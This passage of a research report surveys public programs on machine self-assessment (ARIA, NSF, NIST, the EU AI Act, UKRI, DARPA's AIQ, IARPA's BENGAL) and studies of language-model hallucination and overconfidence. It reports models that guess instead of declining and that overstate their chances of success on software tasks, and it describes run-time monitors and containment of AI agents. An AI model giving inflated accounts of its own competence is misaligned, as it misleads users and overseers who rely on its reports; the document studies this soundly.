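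ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the speed of AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the program aims to make society more resilient instead.

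ARIA has therefore given up its original route to influence and much of its work on physical systems, but has kept the idea of checking AI's output by proof. That method suits software better, because a program's code is already a precise mathematical object and can be modeled more faithfully than a robot moving through mud. In DARPA's earlier HACMS program, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Proofs took too much human labor to spread widely, but AI may now remove that obstacle.

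ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The projects will test whether AI can produce proofs for software already in use. The program is due to end in late 2027.

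## Civilian funding and standards: the United States and Europe

ARIA's program has civilian funding, and other civilian agencies have worked on the same problem. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded university research on safe learning systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical guidance and measurement methods, described what a system should do at the limits of its knowledge. The European Union wrote a related duty into law, and Britain funded a program in which lawyers and social scientists worked with engineers.

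### The National Science Foundation's program

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in February 2023 with the philanthropic partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two annual rounds, about as much as DARPA's four CAML contracts. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The partners could observe the reviews, but NSF chose the winners. Only American universities and nonprofits could apply, whereas the CAML contracts all went to companies.

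NSF counted unjustified confidence on unfamiliar inputs as a failure in itself, which it called a silent failure. By this standard, a supply robot that reports 95 percent confidence on its first trip over ice has failed even if it gets across.

Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, why it mattered, and which assumptions about the environment it depended on. They also had to explain how they would measure and validate safety. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked a required section. It would not fund work that made a system safer only by making it more accurate, or research on defending systems against attackers.

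The smaller grants were worth up to $800,000 over three years, and the larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants for a larger grant had to plan experiments on a real learning-enabled system, though it could be scaled down.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each, compared with about $5 million for each CAML contract. Several dealt with the limits of a system's competence:

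- The University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to design learning algorithms that detect data unlike what they normally receive.
- Princeton University planned a supervisor that watches a robot or self-driving car continuously and intervenes when necessary.
- The University of Virginia planned to put existing self-driving software through rare but realistic situations, find where it fails, and improve it so that the failure does not happen again.
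- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina proposed a system called Data-enabled Simplex, which would help machines adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles.

The name of the last project refers to an established design called Simplex, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one before it is too late to prevent an accident. The difficulty is knowing when that is. Suppose the supply robot is driving toward a ditch at speed v, and its brakes slow it at a rate a. It needs this much room to stop:

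stopping distance = v² / 2a

At 2 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 meter per second every second, the robot needs 2 meters to stop. If mud cuts the braking to a quarter of that, it needs 8 meters. A monitor still set for dry ground will hand over to the trusted controller 6 meters too late, and the robot will go into the ditch. A system that could measure its own braking as it drove could switch earlier. This would address a weakness of the monitors in the Assured Autonomy program, which were only as reliable as their designers' assumptions.

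### Putting a margin on what a robot sees

The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory took part in two of the 11 projects. One of them, "Specification-guided Perception-enabled Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning", was in the larger category (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Its researchers planned to develop a way to train agents by trial and error with precise safety guarantees.

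"Conformal" refers to conformal prediction, the method Vanderbilt used to detect unfamiliar images. It can also put a margin of error on a measurement. Suppose the supply robot has estimated the distance to an obstacle 19 times, and engineers have recorded how much each estimate exceeded the true distance. The two largest overestimates were 90 and 40 centimeters. If the next error comes from the same source, it has a 2 in 20, or 10 percent, chance of exceeding 40 centimeters, by the same ranking argument that underlies Vanderbilt's false alarm rate. So when the camera software estimates 3 meters, the robot can report with 90 percent confidence that the obstacle is at least 2.6 meters away, and brake based on that distance.

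A margin like this is a simple form of self-assessment that needs no model of why the camera makes mistakes. It also gives a planner a definite figure to use, so engineers can prove that the robot stops in time whenever the true distance is at least 2.6 meters.

Reinforcement learning makes the guarantee harder to keep, because the robot's policy determines what its camera sees. If further training teaches the robot to take a shortcut past a glass wall, its camera will see reflections that were rare in the 19 earlier measurements, and 40 centimeters may no longer be enough. Engineers would need to measure the errors again after each change in policy, or use a method that allows for the change. A 90 percent guarantee for one image is also little help in predicting errors over a whole trip, because the robot may take thousands of images and make its worst errors in clusters.

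The laboratory's other project, with the University of California, Berkeley, addressed part of this problem. According to NSF, the team wanted to link safety monitoring during operation to earlier design work, and to balance the risks of exploring an unknown environment against the value of the data. NSF's summaries describe the projects' plans but give no results.

### What the funded researchers found missing

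NSF brought its funded investigators together with other safety researchers in Philadelphia in February 2025. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the discussions. Most of the funded investigators came from control theory, robotics-related engineering or formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification). The organizers therefore also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models.

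Some attendees had ties to the defense programs. They included Joydeep Biswas, who worked on introspective perception at UT Austin under a DARPA contract, and researchers from Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania, which had both taken part in Assured Autonomy.

According to the participants, a basic problem with run-time monitors is that the correct answer is usually unavailable while the system is running. On a real road, unlike in BAE's simulator, a monitor has to infer from indirect signs whether an estimate is wrong. Proofs can cover the worst case, but they are hard to scale to large networks and depend on assumptions about the environment. Statistical guarantees suit complex systems better but can miss rare events and may not hold when conditions change.

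Some participants worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system less safe by making it too cautious. A self-driving car that brakes hard at every shadow risks being hit from behind. A monitor's false alarms may therefore be dangerous as well as inconvenient.

The group also wanted shared benchmarks and competitions, which NSF's call had not provided. A neighboring field already has an annual competition in which researchers run their tools for proving properties of neural networks on the same problems. A standard example is a family of small networks that help drones avoid other aircraft, similar to the collision-avoidance network that Collins Aerospace analyzed. The group's examples included no such competition for self-assessment, in which teams might have to predict whether the same robot would succeed on the same unfamiliar ground.

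The program has stopped taking proposals. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* web page now lists the program as archived. NSF had announced only two rounds in the call, so it appears to have ended the program on schedule. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a project outside the first 11, on combining learning methods that use an explicit model of the world with methods that don't. A four-year grant from the second round could run until 2028, so many of the results may not be out yet.

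### NIST's principle of knowledge limits

NIST funded no comparable program, but it gave the idea of self-assessment a place in official guidance. In a report on explainable AI, NIST (2021) proposed four principles:

- **Explanation.** The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes.
- **Meaningful.** The people who use the explanation can understand it.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
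- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

A system can satisfy one part of the fourth principle while violating the other. A supply robot designed for gravel should not cross ice even if it is 95 percent confident, because its confidence comes from experience on gravel. It should also stop on gravel if its camera is too dirty for it to find the path. To meet the first part, the robot needs something like Vanderbilt's detector of unfamiliar images. To meet the second, it needs an estimate of success, such as those from MindfuL or the Colorado group's simulations.

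The principle does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. No single number could work for every task, because the answer depends on what is at stake. If a successful delivery is worth B and losing the robot costs C, sending it is worthwhile when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

Here p is the probability of success. When a lost robot costs four times as much as an ordinary delivery is worth, this gives the 80 percent threshold from the first section. If the cargo is urgently needed blood worth ten times as much as an ordinary delivery, p only has to be above 4/14, or about 29 percent. A robot with a 50 percent chance of success should therefore refuse the ordinary delivery and accept the blood delivery. Someone who knows the stakes has to set the threshold, and a manufacturer often doesn't know them.

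A more serious gap is that the principle concerns how confident the system is, not whether that confidence is justified. The supply robot's overconfident estimator, which gave 90 percent even in mud, would always clear an 80 percent threshold. The principle of explanation accuracy does not close this gap, because a robot can report exactly how it reached a badly calibrated figure. An auditor would need to add a calibration test, such as the Brier score, and choose the conditions for it.

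NIST kept the phrase "knowledge limits" in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, but the framework calls on organizations, rather than the system itself, to act on it. They are to document a system's knowledge limits and show that it can fail safely if someone uses it beyond them. The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI do not include a system's ability to recognize those limits. A company could follow this guidance by providing a good manual and a reliable emergency stop, without building a machine that estimates its own competence.

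### The duty to declare limits in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes such documentation compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Once these rules apply, providers will have to state in a system's instructions for use how accurate it is, which metrics they used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. They will also have to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

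CAML's contractors called these circumstances competence-controlling conditions. A provider that knew its obstacle detector worked well on lit streets and badly on unlit ones could not satisfy the Act by reporting only an average for night driving. The Act therefore requires some of the same information that DARPA wanted from its learning systems.

But the Act puts the duty on the provider, who can meet it with a document written before the system goes into use. A manual can warn that the camera is unreliable at dusk, but the operator has to notice that it is getting dark. The duty also covers only circumstances the provider knows about or could foresee. Charles River's team, for example, discovered its Amidar player's weakness only by chance. DARPA started CAML because of doubts about such advance statements.

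The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no general minimum, so its effect will depend heavily on technical standards for each kind of product. It also excludes systems exclusively for military use, including the vehicles DARPA had in mind.

### Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems program

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes much of Britain's public research money, chose a broader subject than NSF did. Its £33.9 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems program covered law, ethics and public attitudes as well as engineering.

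King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* describes a central hub, led by the University of Southampton, that ran from September 2020 to August 2024. The hub had £11.7 million, of which £4 million was for small projects to try out new ideas, and seven research "nodes" had £3 million each.

UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* announced six nodes. EPSRC (2021), the research council for engineering and physical sciences, offered up to £3 million for as many as four 30-month grants on responsibility, apparently in place of a seventh node. Applicants had to involve other disciplines, particularly the social sciences, arts and humanities.

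The trust node was the closest to machine self-assessment. According to Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, the university's researchers, led by Helen Hastie, studied how to manage trust between people and autonomous systems. If the aim is appropriate trust, this will sometimes mean lowering trust, as when a robot reports that it is likely to fail.

In March 2024 the program held a two-day public event with talks, demonstrations and an exhibition. The brochure, the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Showcase 2024* (2024), gives the aim as systems that are trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice by the public, government and industry. Such demonstrations can show that a robot works and let visitors question its makers, but they are not scored tests like SAIL-ON's trials.

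The main published evaluation, the *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) by Technopolis, an outside consultancy, covers the whole £831 million fund that paid for this program and 33 others. It reports that information from the program helped the Department for Transport develop its 2025 *Transport AI Action Plan*. The department clearly used the research, though in policy rather than in a machine.

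Technopolis judged the fund good value for money, largely because of how much other people used its research. Projects reported 1.78 contributions to public policy for every £1 million spent, compared with 0.64 across UKRI. Their papers received 65 percent more citations than the world average for their fields, compared with 34 percent more for British papers in general. However, Technopolis had final impact evaluations from only five of the 34 programs, and it found no evidence yet of social benefits beyond the use of research in policy and practice.

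These figures provide little information about autonomous systems in particular. The eight detailed case studies in the technical annex, Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), do not include the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems program. Citations also don't show whether a method works. A paper on robots that report their confidence could be widely cited even if those reports misled operators.

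Some of the work continues under Responsible AI UK, which the hub's former director leads. Its *UK RAi Annual Report 2025* (2025) includes a project on how people understand robot autonomy in public places, but most of the organization's subjects are broader, including health care, regulation and the limitations of language models in medicine. Responsible AI UK also wrote *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* with the European Trustworthy AI Association, drawing lessons from the British program and from Confiance.AI, a French program on trustworthy AI for industry.

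### How the civilian and defense programs compare

The civilian funders left researchers more freedom to choose their problems, and this made their results harder to compare.

| Program | Who defined success | Demonstrations | Public account of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Each team, for its own system | Experiments on an actual system, for larger grants | An outcomes report for each grant |
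| UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | The fund set broad aims; researchers proposed the projects | A public showcase | Papers and an outside evaluation of the whole fund |
| DARPA's CAML | DARPA, with shared metrics | Planned on military platforms | Contractors' papers, but no final evaluation |
| DARPA's SAIL-ON | Separate testing teams, with shared metrics | On a military problem | A retrospective without the main scores |

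DARPA was better than NSF at setting up comparisons between methods. In SAIL-ON, it gave teams the same games, hid the changes from them and scored them the same way. One NSF-funded team could guarantee the safety of a power grid while another stress-tested a car, and both could succeed without anyone learning which method was better. However, DARPA dropped the common test problems it had planned for its Explainable AI program.

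The civilian programs have stronger rules on openness. Every NSF grant holder must write a report on the project's outcomes for the general public, which NSF posts exactly as submitted. These reports are brief, and the researchers write them about their own work, so they can't replace an independent test. But they would at least show what each team thought it had achieved, which is missing from the public record for two of CAML's four contractors. A program that combined SAIL-ON's testing with NSF's reporting rules would let outsiders see how well each method worked.

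### American civilian funding since 2025

NSF's finances became much less certain after the program's last deadline. In 2025 the agency canceled more than a thousand grants, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by more than half for fiscal 2026. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026. These events can't explain why the safety program stopped taking proposals more than a year earlier, but they make it harder for universities to plan a successor.

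Alur and colleagues argue that this kind of research particularly needs public money, because companies struggle to profit from safety and give it lower priority. The argument is strongest for basic questions, such as what a monitor can infer without knowing the correct answer, since any competitor can use the result. It is weaker for finished products. Shield AI, for example, has a commercial reason to develop its run-time monitors because it is designing them to meet a published standard.

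## Do the programs' lessons carry over to language models?

Most research in the defense and civilian programs involved robots, simulated vehicles or game-playing agents. The best-known AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. They can fail in the same way as an overconfident supply robot, because a model that can't answer a question correctly can still write something that reads like an answer.

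### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the model has no search tools and that its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The company then calculates a hallucination rate:

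hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25 percent, although only 10 of its 70 answers, or about 14 percent, were wrong.

The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Leading models' results vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for its Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's next models did worse, with November rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI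 has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A low rate can come at the price of unanswered questions. The published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The best choice of model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Opus scores highest. If the penalty equals the value of a right answer, Carbon comes first with a net score of 54, ahead of Opus with 48 and Argon with 46. If the penalty is four times that value, as with the lost robot, the two Gemini models tie at about 40 and Opus falls below zero.

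The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because the models state no probabilities. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. The rate also can't show why a model guesses. Its network may contain no information about which answers are likely to be wrong, or the network may contain that information and the model may answer anyway.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* puts much of the blame on incentives. Most rankings count only right answers, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. On the SimpleQA test, for example, a ranking by accuracy would put OpenAI's o4-mini above its gpt-5-thinking-mini. The o4-mini model got 24 percent of questions right and 75 percent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest.

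Some rankings now penalize guessing. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October bases 10 percent of the score on accuracy on these factual questions and 5 percent on avoiding hallucination. For a model that gets 60 percent right and never guesses, one more guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 56 percent likely to be right. A separate index for models that make quick decisions, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in November, also takes into account how confident the model was in each answer.

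### Predicting success at a task

An agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps, and its user would like to know early whether it will succeed. The simplest method is to ask the model for its probability of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports the estimates models gave for 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could do.

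Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and accepting only the feasible ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models saw how their earlier contracts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract and began to make money, even though it was no better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, so the losses came from errors in those estimates.

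In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 harder software tasks and another agent, running on the same model, predict whether the first would succeed. The ranking score is the one from the Navy project, and guessing scores 0.5 on it.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted success, after the work | Ranking score, before the work | Ranking score, after the work |
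|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not improve predictions and may have made them worse, although the differences are too small to be sure with 100 tasks. In one case, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success beforehand and correctly identified the main risk. After it saw a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82 percent, but the solution failed. Predictions during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, but it fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed.

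Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally. Recalibration, as used on the Navy project's robot arm, would have corrected the overconfidence better but would not have improved the ranking of solutions.

More capable models have since replaced these, but greater capability alone can hide the problem. Like the supply robot's flat estimator, an agent that always predicts a 73 percent chance of success becomes perfectly calibrated once it succeeds that often.

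Newer work still finds that language models are overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested how well models could estimate their chances of success on two sets of command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. The best calibrated, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on the two sets, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Such estimates matter most for small models, because a common way to save money is to start with a cheap model and pass the tasks it can't do to a stronger one.

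Stated confidence worked much better at the end of a different kind of task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult questions using web searches and state their confidence at every step. The average ranking score was 0.85 at the last step but no more than 0.60 halfway through. The models often dropped one line of search and began another, so their confidence halfway through was often about a search they later abandoned. On one set of questions, 87 percent of runs included such a switch, and the average run had 8.5 switches. Li and colleagues recommend letting the model finish and starting again if its final confidence is low.

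Two differences may explain why final confidence was useful for research but not for software. An agent can check a web answer against the clues in the question. Software has to pass tests that the agent never sees, and the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment could read the code but not run it. An agent that could write and run its own tests might predict its success better.

### Repeated answers, internal activity and training

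Instead of asking for a number, researchers can run the model several times and measure how far the answers agree. One measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If six of eight runs give one answer and the other two give two different answers, the entropy is 0.74. It is 0 if all eight agree and 2.08 if all eight differ. In Li and colleagues' tests, final stated confidence did better than the agreement measures on both sets of web-browsing questions, but a version of semantic entropy did better on a set of expert-level academic questions. Measuring agreement takes eight times as much computation and usually requires finished answers, so it usually can't provide a warning partway through a run. It also fails when a model has learned something false, because the model may give the same wrong answer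 all eight times.

Another method uses the network's internal activity. Researchers record the activations h just before the model begins its answer, then train a probe, a small model that converts them to a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on problems for which they already know whether the model succeeded. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used probes to decide which of several models should receive each mathematics problem. On one set of problems, this method matched the best model's accuracy at up to 70 percent lower cost.

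Probes worked less well as models reasoned for longer. When the open model GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, but the probe's ranking score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe recovered most of the loss. The decline is a problem because the strongest models rely on long reasoning, and a probe that runs before the reasoning starts can't take account of what happens during it. The activations also reflected a problem's difficulty for people more accurately than the model's chance of solving it.

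Training can improve the stated number itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence at each step of simulated tasks such as household chores. Training rewarded it according to how the whole attempt ended:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, and it is highest on average when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If that chance is 30 percent, stating 30 percent gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 90 percent gives 0.43.

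The calibration error fell from 42 to less than 12 percentage points, and the agent's success rate did not fall. Most of the gain came from recognizing at the first step which tasks the agent would fail. Distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was much harder. Such an agent could help a user decide whether to assign a task, but not when to step in. BAE's MindfuL was better suited to supervision than to deciding which tasks to assign.

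Hathidara also checked whether the trained confidence merely reflected the step number and the length of the output. In recorded runs, a predictor that used only those two beat the trained confidence in two of three environments. After correction for both, the trained confidence still had ranking scores of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model's were near 0.5.

This kind of training needs many tasks with definite outcomes, and business plans and legal advice often don't have them. Hathidara also trained the model separately for each environment, so the results don't show that the skill would transfer to unfamiliar work.

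Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer, but the penalty they choose for mistakes then determines how sure the model must be before it answers. No single threshold suits both a pub quiz and a question about a drug dose, and NIST's principle of knowledge limits has the same problem. If the model gives a calibrated probability instead, users can set their own threshold.

### DARPA's AIQ and IARPA's BENGAL

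In May 2024, DARPA announced its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program, which covers generative models. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes the aim as guaranteeing what an AI system can do, when it will or won't do it, and why. In the announcement, DARPA (2024) objected that the usual tests resemble quizzes for people. A model that passes such a test may fail if someone rewords the questions, so its score does not justify a guarantee.

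CAML's systems estimated their own competence, whereas AIQ's mathematicians try to predict a model's performance from the outside, so the model's statements about itself don't matter. AIQ's approach is closer to that of the Assured Autonomy program.

DARPA left the choice of mathematics to bidders but suggested several tools. One is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a quantity can change:

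|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × distance(x, y)

Suppose tests put a model's success rate at 90 percent on problems of type x, and type y is at a distance of 0.1 from x. If the success rate can change by at most K = 0.5 per unit of distance, it must be at least 85 percent on type y, and no further tests are needed. It is hard to find a measure of distance for which K is small. If swapping two words can turn a right answer into a wrong one, the guarantee is worthless under any measure that treats the two wordings as close, because K is then very large.

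GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* lists guarantees at three levels: specific problems, classes of problems and "natural" classes of problems. Some teams develop the theory and others test it at scale, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* says the company leads the testing and is building its MAGNET toolkit for it. The program manager, Patrick Shafto, planned to review the first year's progress in a 2026 conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. In the abstract, he gives no results and writes that there is still essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how a model will perform in use.

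The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, runs a program called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL). The program looks for ways to detect, describe and reduce the weaknesses of language models. IARPA's *BENGAL Presentation* (2023) gives the goal as letting analysts work "resiliently with imperfect models". A typical use would be summarizing reports in several languages, according to IARPA's *BENGAL*.

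IARPA's draft technical description *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023) calls the program a "super seedling" and divides the work into two phases. IARPA's director, Rick Muller, later said that the agency had chosen who would do the research, MeriTalk reports. Muller described the research as a study of how bias enters models and how much they hallucinate. A method for detecting hallucinations could alert an analyst to them in a summary, but BENGAL's stated goals don't require a model to estimate its own chance of being right.

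The topic on generative AI in the Pentagon's MURI call for fiscal 2026 may come closer.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Several of the earlier methods depend on a manageable list of conditions. BAE's engineers could vary rain, snow and light, and the Navy project's programmers could write a checker for each assumption. Nobody can write such a list for a model that answers questions on any subject, especially when wording can matter as much as content. Artificial Analysis' revised decision index tests sensitivity to phrasing and format by presenting 120 questions with reordered options, swapped labels or negated wording. This measures how consistent a model's probabilities are, but it doesn't identify which other changes would matter.

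The list of conditions to record gets shorter when the job is narrow. A company that uses a model only to repair its own software could record the programming language, the size of each change and whether tests exist, then count successes under each condition. CAML's approach could work there, though it would describe the model's competence only at that company's repairs.

A language model's stated confidence also comes from a different process. The Colorado robot computes its confidence from simulated trips, so an engineer can inspect the simulator and find, for example, that its mud is too shallow. A language model produces "85 percent" the same way it produces the rest of its text, and the number need not come from a calculation of the odds. Before attempting the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99 percent on average, but it succeeded at 22 percent of them.

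Repeated runs resemble the Colorado simulations more closely, but they are also circular, because the same model produces both the answers and the evidence for them. Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. When Kaddour and colleagues had models from different companies review each other's work, the reviewers were still overconfident.

Private ownership is another obstacle. DARPA could specify what CAML's contractors had to measure, and SRI's software could use every output of the networks it analyzed, but the companies that own the strongest language models don't release their internals. Li and colleagues tested only open models because they needed the probability of each word, and outsiders can't train probes without access to activations. According to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, AIQ aims to develop methods on open models that will eventually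 work on proprietary ones without access to their internals. This relies on the two kinds of model having similar designs, which may not be enough. The gap between Google's 4 percent and OpenAI's 59 percent suggests that companies' training choices matter a great deal.

### What still applies, and signs of influence

The programs' most useful lesson is to compare a system's estimate of its own performance with what happens. CAML's fidelity metric requires only a stated probability and an outcome, so it can be used for language models as well as cars. The recent studies use the same kind of measure.

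SAIL-ON kept the people who tested systems separate from the people who built them, and that lesson also carries over to language models. Artificial Analysis keeps its factual questions secret so that developers can't train on them. But it is a private company, and no government program requires developers to submit their models to its tests.

The larger gap is the lack of experiments on what people do with the estimates. Barkan and colleagues tested how models act on their own confidence, and Li and colleagues tested whether software should restart a run, but neither experiment shows what a person would do. In Colorado's experiment, people followed a robot's confidence reports even when software had chosen the reports at random. If programmers follow an agent's estimates in the same way when it predicts a 73 percent success rate and succeeds 35 percent of the time, they will accept a lot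 of faulty code. Researchers could test this by giving programmers the same finished work with accurate estimates, inflated estimates or none, and counting the errors they accept.

There is little evidence that the earlier programs directly influenced this research. Barkan and colleagues, Hathidara, and Lugoloobi and colleagues don't name any of the programs in their reviews of earlier work. Kaddour and colleagues instead extend a 2022 paper in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Hathidara, Li and colleagues, and Lugoloobi and colleagues also cite that paper. Similar metrics are not evidence of influence either, since the Brier score is decades older than the programs.

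The links through people and organizations are clearer but narrow. Kitware, which built XAITK, now leads the testing for AIQ, and NIST is DARPA's partner in the program. NSF's 2025 workshop included both language model specialists and Joydeep Biswas of the introspective perception project. Sid Black, one of Barkan's coauthors, also works in government, but at the UK AI Security Institute, which has no evident connection to the earlier programs.
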